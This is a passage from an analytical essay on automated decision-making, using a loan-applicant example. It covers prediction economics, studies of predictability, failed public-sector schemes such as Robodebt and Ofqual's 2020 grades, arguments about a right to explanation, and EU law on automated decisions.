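The lender now tests a model on those 1,000 applicants, none of whom were in the training data. Using the model, the lender would have refused the 100 people rated riskiest, 60 of whom repaid. That leaves 820 repaid loans and 80 defaults, for a profit of 820 − 3 × 80 = 580 thousand euros. Prediction is therefore worth 60 thousand euros before running costs, but 60 people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

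Accuracy would be a poor guide here. Lending to everyone is the right decision for 880 applicants, while the model makes the right decision for only 860 (the 820 who get loans and repay, and the 40 it refuses who would have defaulted). The model is less accurate than lending to everyone, but it makes more money because a default costs three times what a repayment earns.

The lender should also compare the model with other ways of selecting. Suppose it tries a simple rule that refuses the 100 applicants with the most debt relative to income, and asks loan officers to pick 100 people to refuse without knowing who repaid. Officers cost 60 euros per file, and the model costs 20 thousand euros a year to run. All the money in this table is in thousands of euros:

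| Way of deciding | Refused but would have repaid | Loans that default | Profit before running costs | Profit after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 0 | 120 | 520 | 520 |
| Simple rule | 66 | 86 | 556 | 556 |
| Officers read every file | 63 | 83 | 568 | 508 |
| Model | 60 | 80 | 580 | 560 |
| Model, with officers reviewing its refusals | 44 | 84 | 584 | 558 |

After running costs, the model leaves the lender 40 thousand euros better off than lending to everyone, but only 4 thousand better off than the simple rule. Having officers review the 100 refusals costs the lender 2 thousand euros and gets loans to 16 more people who would repay. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that applicants may find it easy to tell an officer something that isn't on the form, and that a lender who judges such information too expensive to consider may be counting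 only its own costs.

The totals also don't show who the 60 wrongly refused people are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and 45 of the 60 come from this group. Then the model wrongly refuses more than a fifth of self-employed applicants and about 2% of everyone else. But it also spares 40 people a debt they couldn't have repaid, which counts in its favour even for someone who doesn't care about the lender's profit.

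Let r be the number of people who would have repaid among the 100 the model refuses. Refusing them is worth 3 × (100 − r) − r, or 300 − 4r, thousand euros. This is €60,000 at r = 60. At r = 61 it falls to €56,000, and after running costs the model is no better than the simple rule. At r = 70 it is €20,000, and after running costs the model is no better than lending to everyone. Chance could easily move r by five in either direction, so one year's applicants can't show that the model beats the rule. The lender could record the model's decisions for several years while still lending to everyone, and agree now to drop the model if r averages 61 or more.

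Mara's lender would have to make some test loans first, because it has no outcomes for the people it refused.

### How well can anyone predict people's lives?

A model is worth using only if the outcome is predictable enough. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well life outcomes can be predicted, using a study of families whose children were born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. They could train their models on the outcomes of half the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on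 families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of giving everyone the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the training average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the teams. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that choosing a better method wouldn't have helped much.

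A prediction with a low score can still be useful. If the lender's model gave its riskiest 100 applicants an estimate of 0.60 and everyone else 0.91, its R² would be only about 0.08, yet the lender would earn an extra 60 thousand euros, before running costs, by refusing those 100. But a low score means that many individual predictions will be wrong, which matters more when a mistake could take a child from her parents than when it could deny someone a discount. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether the achievable accuracy suits the decision, whether a complex model predicts better than simple models or experts, and whether any gain is worth its cost. According to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), for example, the credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than simpler ones and kept the simpler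 ones because people could interpret them.

A newer challenge answers much of the objection that the 160 teams had too few families to learn from and used methods from 2017. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use government records on about 6 million people, and their methods included a large language model. The best model that used these records found 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it predicted would have one did. The language model did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people brought little improvement.

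A survey of 1,382 people predicted births better than the records of millions, even after the researchers adjusted for how common births were in each group. Most of the survey's predictive power came from one question, which asked people whether and when they intended to have children. An organisation might therefore learn more by asking people a direct question than by collecting more records about them. Asking works less well when the answer affects what people get. Every loan applicant, for example, has a reason to say that she will repay.

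Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was unavoidable. They simulated chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and found that even a model that predicted everything else perfectly would make some mistakes. But the best real models were much less accurate than that, so better data or methods might still improve them. Births differ from loan defaults, and a lender can't learn from either challenge how predictable its own borrowers are.

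### Accurate warnings that may not have helped

Even an accurate prediction is useful only if someone can act on it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that estimates whether pupils will finish high school on time. Wisconsin launched it in 2012 so that schools could direct help to the pupils at highest risk. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and race.

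The system ranked pupils well. Among roughly 215,000 pupils, nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high risk. Its AUC was 0.80, which means that if you picked at random one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system would have an 80% chance of ranking the second as higher risk.

To test whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off the system uses to assign labels. These pupils are nearly identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label and whatever help followed. A high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The system may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate covers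 only pupils near the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how much the system helped those at the highest risk.

Perdomo and colleagues then compared a model trained on all the available information with a simpler one trained only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk of not graduating on time. Of the pupils selected by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected by the school-based model. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, helping 4,400 pupils selected by either model would produce about 220 more on-time graduates.

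The two models are equally good only if help works equally well for both groups, which the study assumes but doesn't test. The school-based model would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. But it needs no individual records, and it suggests help for whole schools, such as smaller classes. Five high schools accounted for 10% of the pupils who left without a diploma, so the state had little need for a model to decide where to start.

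The state should also have asked which pupils the system's mistakes harmed. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, the system gave White pupils a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils before classmates at equal risk. A high-risk label can itself be a burden. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former pupil, who objected that schools were labelling children before giving them a chance.

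### Seven recurring flaws

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these affect predictive optimisation in general. They searched 387 news reports, papers and other documents, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight consequential ones, covering bail, child protection, hiring, college dropout, credit, suicide prevention, health care and life insurance. They looked for seven flaws in each:

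- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't keep her.
- The target may differ from what people care about, as when a health programme predicted costs instead of illness.
- The people a system judges may differ from those in its training data. In some places that use a US bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its data.
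- The outcome may be hard to predict. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but an outside study measured 0.63.
- Mistakes may fall unequally on different groups, and no adjustment to the model can equalise every kind of mistake when the groups have different rates of the outcome.
- Letting people contest decisions properly costs money, which reduces the savings from automation.
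- People may change their behaviour to suit the system. A proposed US score would have given kidneys to the patients expected to gain the most years of life, so patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant. This would have given people a reason not to look after their kidneys.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that people should presume predictive optimisation is illegitimate unless its developers can answer these objections, and they give developers 27 questions to address. They expect more from a system when its decisions have severe consequences, when people can't go elsewhere, and when it imposes a burden such as detention rather than offering an opportunity.

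The evidence that the flaws are common is good, though some of it comes from similar systems rather than the eight in the study. It is a weaker reason to prefer fixed rules or human decision-makers, because Wang and colleagues didn't look for the same flaws in those. Caseworkers also make more mistakes about some groups than others, and people also adapt to fixed rules. Wang and colleagues could reply that they are holding developers to the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers claim. That is a fair reason to make developers provide evidence, but an agency still has to choose among the available methods.

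One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which picks at random among people who meet a minimum standard. This would suit the city with 400 rent grants if it couldn't reliably tell which qualified applicants would benefit most. A lottery would be a bad way for a lender to choose whom to refuse. If the lender in the example refused 100 of its 1,000 applicants at random, its expected profit would fall from 520,000 to 468,000 euros, because most of those refused would have repaid. Wang and colleagues also advise against lotteries for setting bail.

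### Bail and the best case for prediction

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with judges, using records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City. Judges there could legally consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. In a simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail would have reduced failures to return by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to return.

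Nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers used differences between judges. Because courts assigned cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could take the people a lenient judge had released, have the model choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compare its results with the stricter judge's. This is a much better test than measuring accuracy only on people whom judges chose to release.

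Bail suits prediction unusually well because the law sets a narrow goal, courts soon learn whether someone returned, and jail reliably stops a person from missing a hearing. In earlier work, Kleinberg and colleagues compared such problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where you need only know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues respond that real decisions are rarely like this, because setting a higher bail can make someone more likely to reoffend. They also say courts could help defendants get to their hearings instead of punishing those predicted to miss them. The New York study compared a model with judges, so it can't show whether reminders or free transport would have worked better than either.

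A simulation also can't show what judges will do when they see a model's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believe was the first real randomised trial of giving a judge risk scores. For a random selection of cases, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains how to use such a trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with advice, and the algorithm alone. In the paper's own trial, the advice didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

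The trial tested a simpler tool in a different court, so it doesn't refute the New York result. But it shows that good simulation results for one tool aren't a reason for a court to adopt another. The recent trial in US college admissions supports the same conclusion, since seeing a higher score had no clear effect on whom officers admitted.

Trials also need to measure how people use the advice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which studies college advising, notes that a rise in false alarms might change how much advisers rely on a tool, so a result from one trial may not hold later. It suggests randomly assigning advisers to students, to separate the effect of the adviser's judgement from that of the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials by whether they randomise individual decisions, individual decision-makers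 or groups of decision-makers. If the lender randomises individual decisions, an officer who sees estimates for half her files may start judging the other half differently. Giving estimates to half the officers instead avoids that problem but requires more officers.

### Three schemes that failed in different ways

The most expensive mistake of the three schemes involved no machine learning. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her annual income was 26,000 dollars, so the scheme would count her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she had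 no job. The government could then demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to, unless she could prove that she hadn't earned that money while claiming them.

Officials could have exposed the fault before the scheme began by asking whether an average shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight. They could have answered this by comparing a few hundred averages with payslips. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposal didn't fit the law. Nobody had to stop the project because of that advice, and the government continued the scheme until 2019. In 2020 it agreed to repay about 720 million dollars.

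England's exam grades in 2020 were a harder case, because every alternative had serious faults. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to keep grades in line with earlier years. Teachers ranked their students, and for large classes the model assigned grades mainly from the school's past results. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in a subject, its best student would probably not get it either, however good she was. Students in small classes kept their teachers' more generous grades, which favoured private schools. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days of publishing the results.

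Someone could have found this fault in the spring of 2020 by asking what would happen to a student who was much better than her school's past results. In July, a month before students got their grades, a parliamentary committee did call for Ofqual to publish the model. But the government's replacement for the model, which mostly used teachers' grades, raised the share of top A-level grades from about a quarter to nearly two fifths. Ofqual's chair later told MPs that its first advice had been to hold exams with students sitting apart. So it would have been most useful to ask in March whether to cancel the exams.

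Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate before the city paid anything (*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, 2025). The city used an interpretable model, tested it for bias, and adjusted the training data when it found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model showed new biases against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city ended the project.

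Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because a live trial didn't show that it did better than caseworkers on new applications. Only a live trial could test this, and the city ran one before adopting the model. But a council representing welfare recipients had objected before the trial that the city shouldn't use such a model on them at all. Taking that objection more seriously could have saved the city years of work. Amsterdam's experience is a good argument for running small trials with a real possibility of stopping, and for settling the goal before paying for a model.

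### Forms that ask for a reason

Some governments have forms on which officials explain why they want to automate. The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the government in 2021, starts with the reasons for using an algorithm, its goals and its legal basis, and covers the data and the model later. This order is sensible, and Robodebt should have failed the question about legal basis.

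Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must state why they are automating, with possible answers such as clearing a backlog or improving decisions. The system is then scored for risk and assigned to one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a person make the final decision. No level forbids a project, so a department with a poor reason for automating can still go ahead if it meets the requirements.

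The *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Anna Kawakami, Amanda Coston and colleagues, addresses the choice to automate more directly. They designed it with officials, developers, frontline workers and community advocates in the United States to help agencies discuss whether to pursue a proposed AI project at all. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) had already argued that such discussions should centre on whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. The guidebook is well suited to finding a bad idea early, because frontline workers often know why a recorded outcome is misleading. But it is voluntary, so an agency that has already decided can ignore it.

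There is little good evidence that such assessments stop projects. Canadian departments publish assessments of systems they plan to use, so projects that officials dropped after trying to fill in the form may not appear. The study of the guidebook mainly covers how people helped design it, not what agencies later did with it. Requiring a written reason probably discourages some weak proposals, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

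There is better evidence that outside criticism and measured results stop projects. According to Wang and colleagues, Oregon withdrew a child protection tool after critics described racial bias in a similar one, and Epic stopped selling its general sepsis model after the outside study and news reports. The kidney score never reached patients, partly because people recognised beforehand that it would reward poor health. An assessment would be more likely to stop a project if it had to include a comparison with a simple rule, a stopping condition, and the name of someone outside the project with the power to enforce that condition.

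## Which questions to press, and who can demand an answer

Mara could ask about her file, the formula, the measure of error, the old loans, the cut-off and the choice to automate. Räz argues that none of these is off limits in principle, but Mara can't pursue them all, because she and the people who would have to answer have limited time. She should choose which questions to press based on what she wants to do with the answers. Whether she can insist on an answer depends on what the lender owes her, morally and by law.

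### Working backwards from a goal

Buchholz starts from a principle about rational inquiry: given an aim, you ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further it. To apply this to explanations, he separates four things:

- The topic is what someone wants explained, such as one prediction or the whole model.
- The stakeholder is the person who will receive the explanation.
- The goal is what the explanation is for, such as contesting a refusal.
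- The instrument is the method that produces the explanation, such as LIME or a counterfactual.

You choose the method last, after deciding what the person wants to achieve and what she would have to understand to achieve it. If Mara wants a loan next month, a few counterfactuals will be enough, but to show that the lender's old records are misleading, she needs someone to check the files and refit the formula.

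Buchholz uses the scheme to assess counterfactuals. He thinks they suit the goal of identifying and contesting a bad decision, but not that of getting a better one next time, because they ignore how changing one part of someone's life affects the rest. He is right about the second goal, as Mara found when a better-paid job reset her length of employment. He seems to overstate their value for the first, since a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision only if it changes a feature that shouldn't matter.

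The scheme also can't determine whose goal counts. The lender may want applicants to accept refusals without fuss, and a short, friendly explanation could serve that goal well while being useless to Mara. So when a company says its explanations work, it is worth asking what they were meant to achieve.

### Different people, different questions

A simpler approach is to give people the answers that suit their role. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) takes six roles from the computer scientist Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who also used a loan system as their example. Operators enter the data, and executors use the output to make decisions. Decision subjects are the applicants, and data subjects are the past borrowers in the training data. Creators build the system, and examiners check it.

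Zednik then matches these roles to questions that the neuroscientist David Marr used to study the brain. For Mara's formula, they would go like this:

- What does the system do? It gives 0.80 for an income of 30 and debts of 12.
- Why does it do that? Among past borrowers, those with more debt repaid less often, and the formula reflects this pattern.
- How does it do it? It multiplies two numbers by their weights and adds the results to 0.80.
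- Where does it do it? This asks which physical parts of the computer carry out those steps.

A bank teller mostly needs to know what the system does, including practical details such as whether to enter the year of birth first. Someone in the back office has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An examiner has to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with risk. Zednik classes the back-office worker's and examiner's questions, along with those of applicants, as questions about why. Questions about how and where are mainly for the system's creators.

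His "why" is narrower than Mara's because it covers why debt counts against her, but not why the cut-off is 0.90 or why a formula decides. He also thinks it reasonable that applicants can't ask how the system works inside, since they own their data but the company owns the structures that process it. That is a reason not to give her the code, but a weak one for refusing any account of how the lender used her details.

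Buchholz objects that one person can want several explanations. A loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the lender refused her and how the model works. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that the six roles leave out policy-makers, ethicists and social scientists, who also have to judge these systems. It also argues that people need to assess a system's values as well as know facts about it.

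In Kasirzadeh's example, a hiring system rejects Nora, a competent candidate. Nora can ask about the training data, the learning process, how the model gets from its inputs to a decision, the features chosen to represent her, and which of those features led to the rejection. The choice of features is easy to overlook because it comes before the system has any input to process. Mara's file has a field for debts but none for the fifteen years in which she paid her rent on time, so no explanation of the 0.80 will mention the rent.

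A role is therefore a good first guess at what someone needs, which her actual goal can override. For a lender that lets officers depart from the formula, the guesses might be:

| Who is asking | Goal | Question to press first | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | To get the loan or contest the refusal | Are my details right, and what put me below the cut-off? | Her file, several counterfactuals and the reason for the cut-off |
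| A loan officer | To know when to depart from the formula | What does the estimate leave out, and for whom is it often wrong? | The list of inputs, and error rates for similar applicants |
| A developer | To find and fix faults | Which records or settings produced this weight? | Training logs, influence scores and a refitted formula |
| A regulator | To protect all applicants | Who bears the mistakes, and would a simpler method do as well? | Results for each group, the loan records and a comparison of methods |

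### What people ask when they can choose

Researchers usually decide in advance what to explain, but in *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask whatever they wanted. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers, and asked each to consider one of two systems. One was an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment agency had planned to use but put on hold in 2021 after privacy objections. The other was a wristband that detects when an older person falls.

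Each participant imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt the system. They had 15 minutes to ask anything, then another 15 with a list of questions that AI practitioners had helped compile. A researcher answered aloud.

The participants asked 187 questions about the system's specifications, such as its inputs and errors, 89 about how people would use it, 69 about the context of its development and deployment, and 43 about data. They were less interested in technical matters than these totals suggest, because they asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after seeing the list. Without the list, they asked about practical use, limitations and mistakes. Those considering the employment algorithm also wanted to know which facts about a person it took into account, and why.

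The participants asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system and nine about whether it was right to use it. Most of the questions about intention concerned the employment algorithm. One person asked what benefit society expected from it. People who saw high risks tended to ask why an organisation wanted the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Eleven of the twelve people considering the wristband voted for it. For the employment algorithm, five people voted in favour, six voted against and one declined to vote.

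This is good evidence that ordinary people, not only philosophers, ask why a system exists. It is weaker evidence about what someone like Mara would ask. People voting on whether to adopt a system have reason to ask about its purpose, whereas someone who has just been refused a loan may care more about her own case. Only a few participants asked how the system would treat a particular example. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited the job-seekers and counsellors through an employment agency and most of the others at one apartment complex.

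The answers made nine people more confident in their vote, but only four said they understood the system better, and six said they understood it less well. A drop in reported understanding isn't necessarily bad, since one job counsellor at first found the algorithm convincing and then noticed that something was missing. Several people knew they had missed something but couldn't say what, and one asked whether the researcher would have voted yes.

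These last reactions are a problem for any system that relies on people to ask. Someone who doesn't know that a formula learns from old records won't ask about the records. A lender could deal with this by giving applicants a short list of questions with the refusal. The list should include some about the records and the reasons for automating, because otherwise it would steer people towards the questions the lender finds easiest to answer.

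### What the lender owes her

Wanting an answer doesn't give Mara a right to one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the best-known argument for such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests and values to those who make decisions about you and to pursue them within an institution.

People depend on institutions that have power over them and that they often can't avoid, such as employers, banks and welfare offices. To look after themselves, they need to know the rules well enough to plan around them, and to be able to object when an institution applies a rule wrongly or has a bad rule. Vredenburgh thinks their interest in doing both is strong enough to justify a right to explanations of how the rules led to the decision and what is supposed to justify the rules.

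The argument supports giving Mara more than counterfactuals. She can use those to plan, but to object she also needs to know why the cut-off is 0.90 and why the lender relies on these records. The argument is stronger if every lender uses the same formula, because then she can't avoid it by applying elsewhere.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that the reasons people want explanations require something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and she suggests judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raise a more practical objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), that most people lack the time, money and expertise to make much use of individual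 rights, so a right to explanation may burden them and give them little protection.

Taylor's objection is strong for a large neural network but very weak for a formula with three numbers. It doesn't apply to the reasons for the cut-off or for automating the decision, because nobody has to extract those from a model. The objection about time and money is harder to answer, as a rough calculation shows.

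Suppose an independent check of the old loan files would cost 20,000 euros and have a 5% chance of finding a mistake that reverses Mara's refusal. If the loan is worth 2,000 euros to her, the check is worth 100, and it would make no sense for her to pay for it or for the lender to run it for her alone. But if the same mistake would have affected 1,000 refused applicants, the check is worth 100,000 euros to them together, so a regulator or a consumer group should ask about the records on their behalf.

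The person affected and an auditor can detect different faults. Mara knows whether she owes 12 thousand, but an auditor looking at averages would never notice an error in that figure. Mara can't see that the formula wrongly refuses far more self-employed people than employees, which an auditor with the right data could find in an afternoon. Judging systems by their outcomes would reveal this disparity but miss the error in Mara's file. This is a good reason to keep an individual right to ask about the file, the prediction and the rule, and to have auditors examine the records and the optimisation.

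The choice to automate doesn't fit neatly into either group. If a welfare office wants to score everyone in a city, those people have a claim, as citizens, to take part in the decision beforehand, and explaining it to each of them afterwards is a poor substitute. A private lender doesn't have to put its methods to a vote, but applicants can still expect it to tell them why it uses a formula, and a regulator can ask whether that reason is true.

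Mara should still be able to raise a question that is left to auditors. She may be the first to suspect a fault, and auditors depend on complaints to know where to look. But she isn't entitled to have the lender run a 20,000-euro investigation whenever she asks.

### What the answers cost

Organisations give several reasons for not answering: trade secrets, other people's privacy, the risk that applicants will game the system, expense, and the confusion that too much information causes. These are all real concerns, but they apply to different questions.

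Trade secrets mainly concern the model. If a lender spent years developing its formula, a competitor could copy it from a full answer. But the lender can show the formula to a court or regulator under a duty of confidence, as the state of Idaho had to do with the data behind its care budgets. Secrecy therefore limits who gets the answer. Buchholz similarly says that company ownership of software and privacy protections on data may prevent people from using an instrument that would serve their aim, but that it remains the one they ought in principle to use.

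Privacy mainly concerns the training data. It is a reason to have an independent checker, rather than Mara, read the past borrowers' files.

The risk of gaming comes from disclosing how the predictor works. Suppose the lender tells applicants that debts of 10 thousand are low enough to qualify at Mara's income, and she borrows 2 thousand from her brother to pay off part of a bank loan. Her recorded debts fall to 10 thousand and her estimated chance of repaying rises to 0.90, but she still owes 12 thousand and her real chance is still 0.80. The lender would break even on average if the estimate were right, but at her real chance its expected loss is 1 thousand euros. This is a good reason to ask applicants about private loans, and perhaps to be less exact about the figures. Gaming is a much stronger reason for secrecy in fraud detection, where the people most interested in the thresholds are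 fraudsters. But knowing which year the old loans come from, or why the lender stopped using officers, doesn't help anyone fake an application.

Cost can limit what people may ask, at least when little is at stake. A counterfactual costs almost nothing once the lender has the software. A written answer from an officer might take as long as reading a file, and so cost the same 60 euros. That is reasonable for a refused loan, but not for every card payment that a bank's fraud model blocks for ten minutes. Retraining the model costs even more, so a lender could fairly ask for a reason for suspicion first.

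If an explanation contains too much information, the lender can give less detail or give it in stages. It could send one page with the main reasons and the cut-off, and provide the error rates and a description of the records on request. Offering the second part doesn't harm applicants who don't want it.

Except for expense, then, these drawbacks are reasons to restrict who receives an answer or how detailed it is, rather than what anyone may ask. The lender's reason for automating should probably be among the easiest things to disclose, because it contains no borrower's data, applicants can't exploit it, and it fits in a paragraph. Possible embarrassment to the lender shouldn't count as a reason to withhold it.

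### What European law lets her demand

Suppose Mara lives in the European Union. Her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 15, she can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about her. If the organisation makes fully automated decisions about her with serious effects, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for her.

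For years, scholars disagreed about whether this included an explanation of a particular decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because the agency's automated system had rated her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result.

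The court added that sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A national rule can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

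The judgment goes further than Zednik's 2019 reading of the law, since "procedure and principles" sounds more like an account of how than of why. It also supplies part of what Buchholz found missing from the GDPR, a statement of what the explanation should enable someone to understand. But a lender may be able to comply by providing a good set of counterfactuals, which hold the formula and the cut-off fixed. The judgment doesn't give Mara a clear right to learn why the lender chose these records or this measure of error.

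Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes these as decisions taken by technical means without meaningful human involvement, and connects the article with a fine of 825 million euros on Uber. It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if one of three conditions holds:

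- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can also give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company and saying that its own staff decide. The Court of Justice addressed this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal how it weighted her details. It argued that it only produced scores and the banks made the decisions.

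The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law would have a gap, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to. This reading is sensible, but it leaves open how much the lender must rely on the score. An officer who follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 probably gives it decisive weight, while one who follows it in 70 may not.

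Mara also has newer rights as a borrower under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. If a lender's assessment of her credit involves automated processing, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and request a review of the decision. These rights apply even if an officer signs each refusal.

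Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's credit, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role is a useful addition because it bears on the decision rule as well as the prediction.

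It is not entirely clear when this right becomes usable. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, postponed the main duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and those rules are in the postponed chapter. Mara would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

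She may not be able to rely on Article 86 even then. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the credit directive largely do. The lender could also argue that a formula with three numbers is too simple to count as an AI system, since the European Commission's guidelines exclude some basic statistical methods. Article 86 would be more useful to someone like Nora if a manager rejected her after looking at a hiring system's score.

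The Act gives regulators much more than it gives Mara. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document what a system is designed to optimise for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the training data came from. Regulators will be able to demand these documents and the data, and in some circumstances the source code. If they have the staff, they will be able to examine the parts of the system that applicants can't.

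### The proposal to weaken the necessity test

The contract condition in Article 22 is a legal version of Mara's last question. A lender that relies on it has to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an automated decision isn't necessary if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. An employer with tens of thousands of applicants might pass this test at the first stage of selection. Mara's lender would find that harder, because its officers could read each file for 60 euros, and the formula isn't necessary just because it's cheaper.

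In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The lender would still have to show that it needed to assess Mara's credit before lending to her, which is easy, but no longer that it needed to do so automatically. Mara could still ask for human intervention afterwards, but her question about why the decision was automated would lose most of its legal force.

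The Commission wanted to make the law clearer, and that aim has some merit. Under a strict test, hardly any automated decision would be necessary, since people made all these decisions before there were computers. But a test that every automated decision passes is just as unhelpful. A middle course would be to ask the lender for evidence that automation gives applicants a benefit, such as faster decisions or fewer mistakes, that its officers couldn't provide at a reasonable cost.

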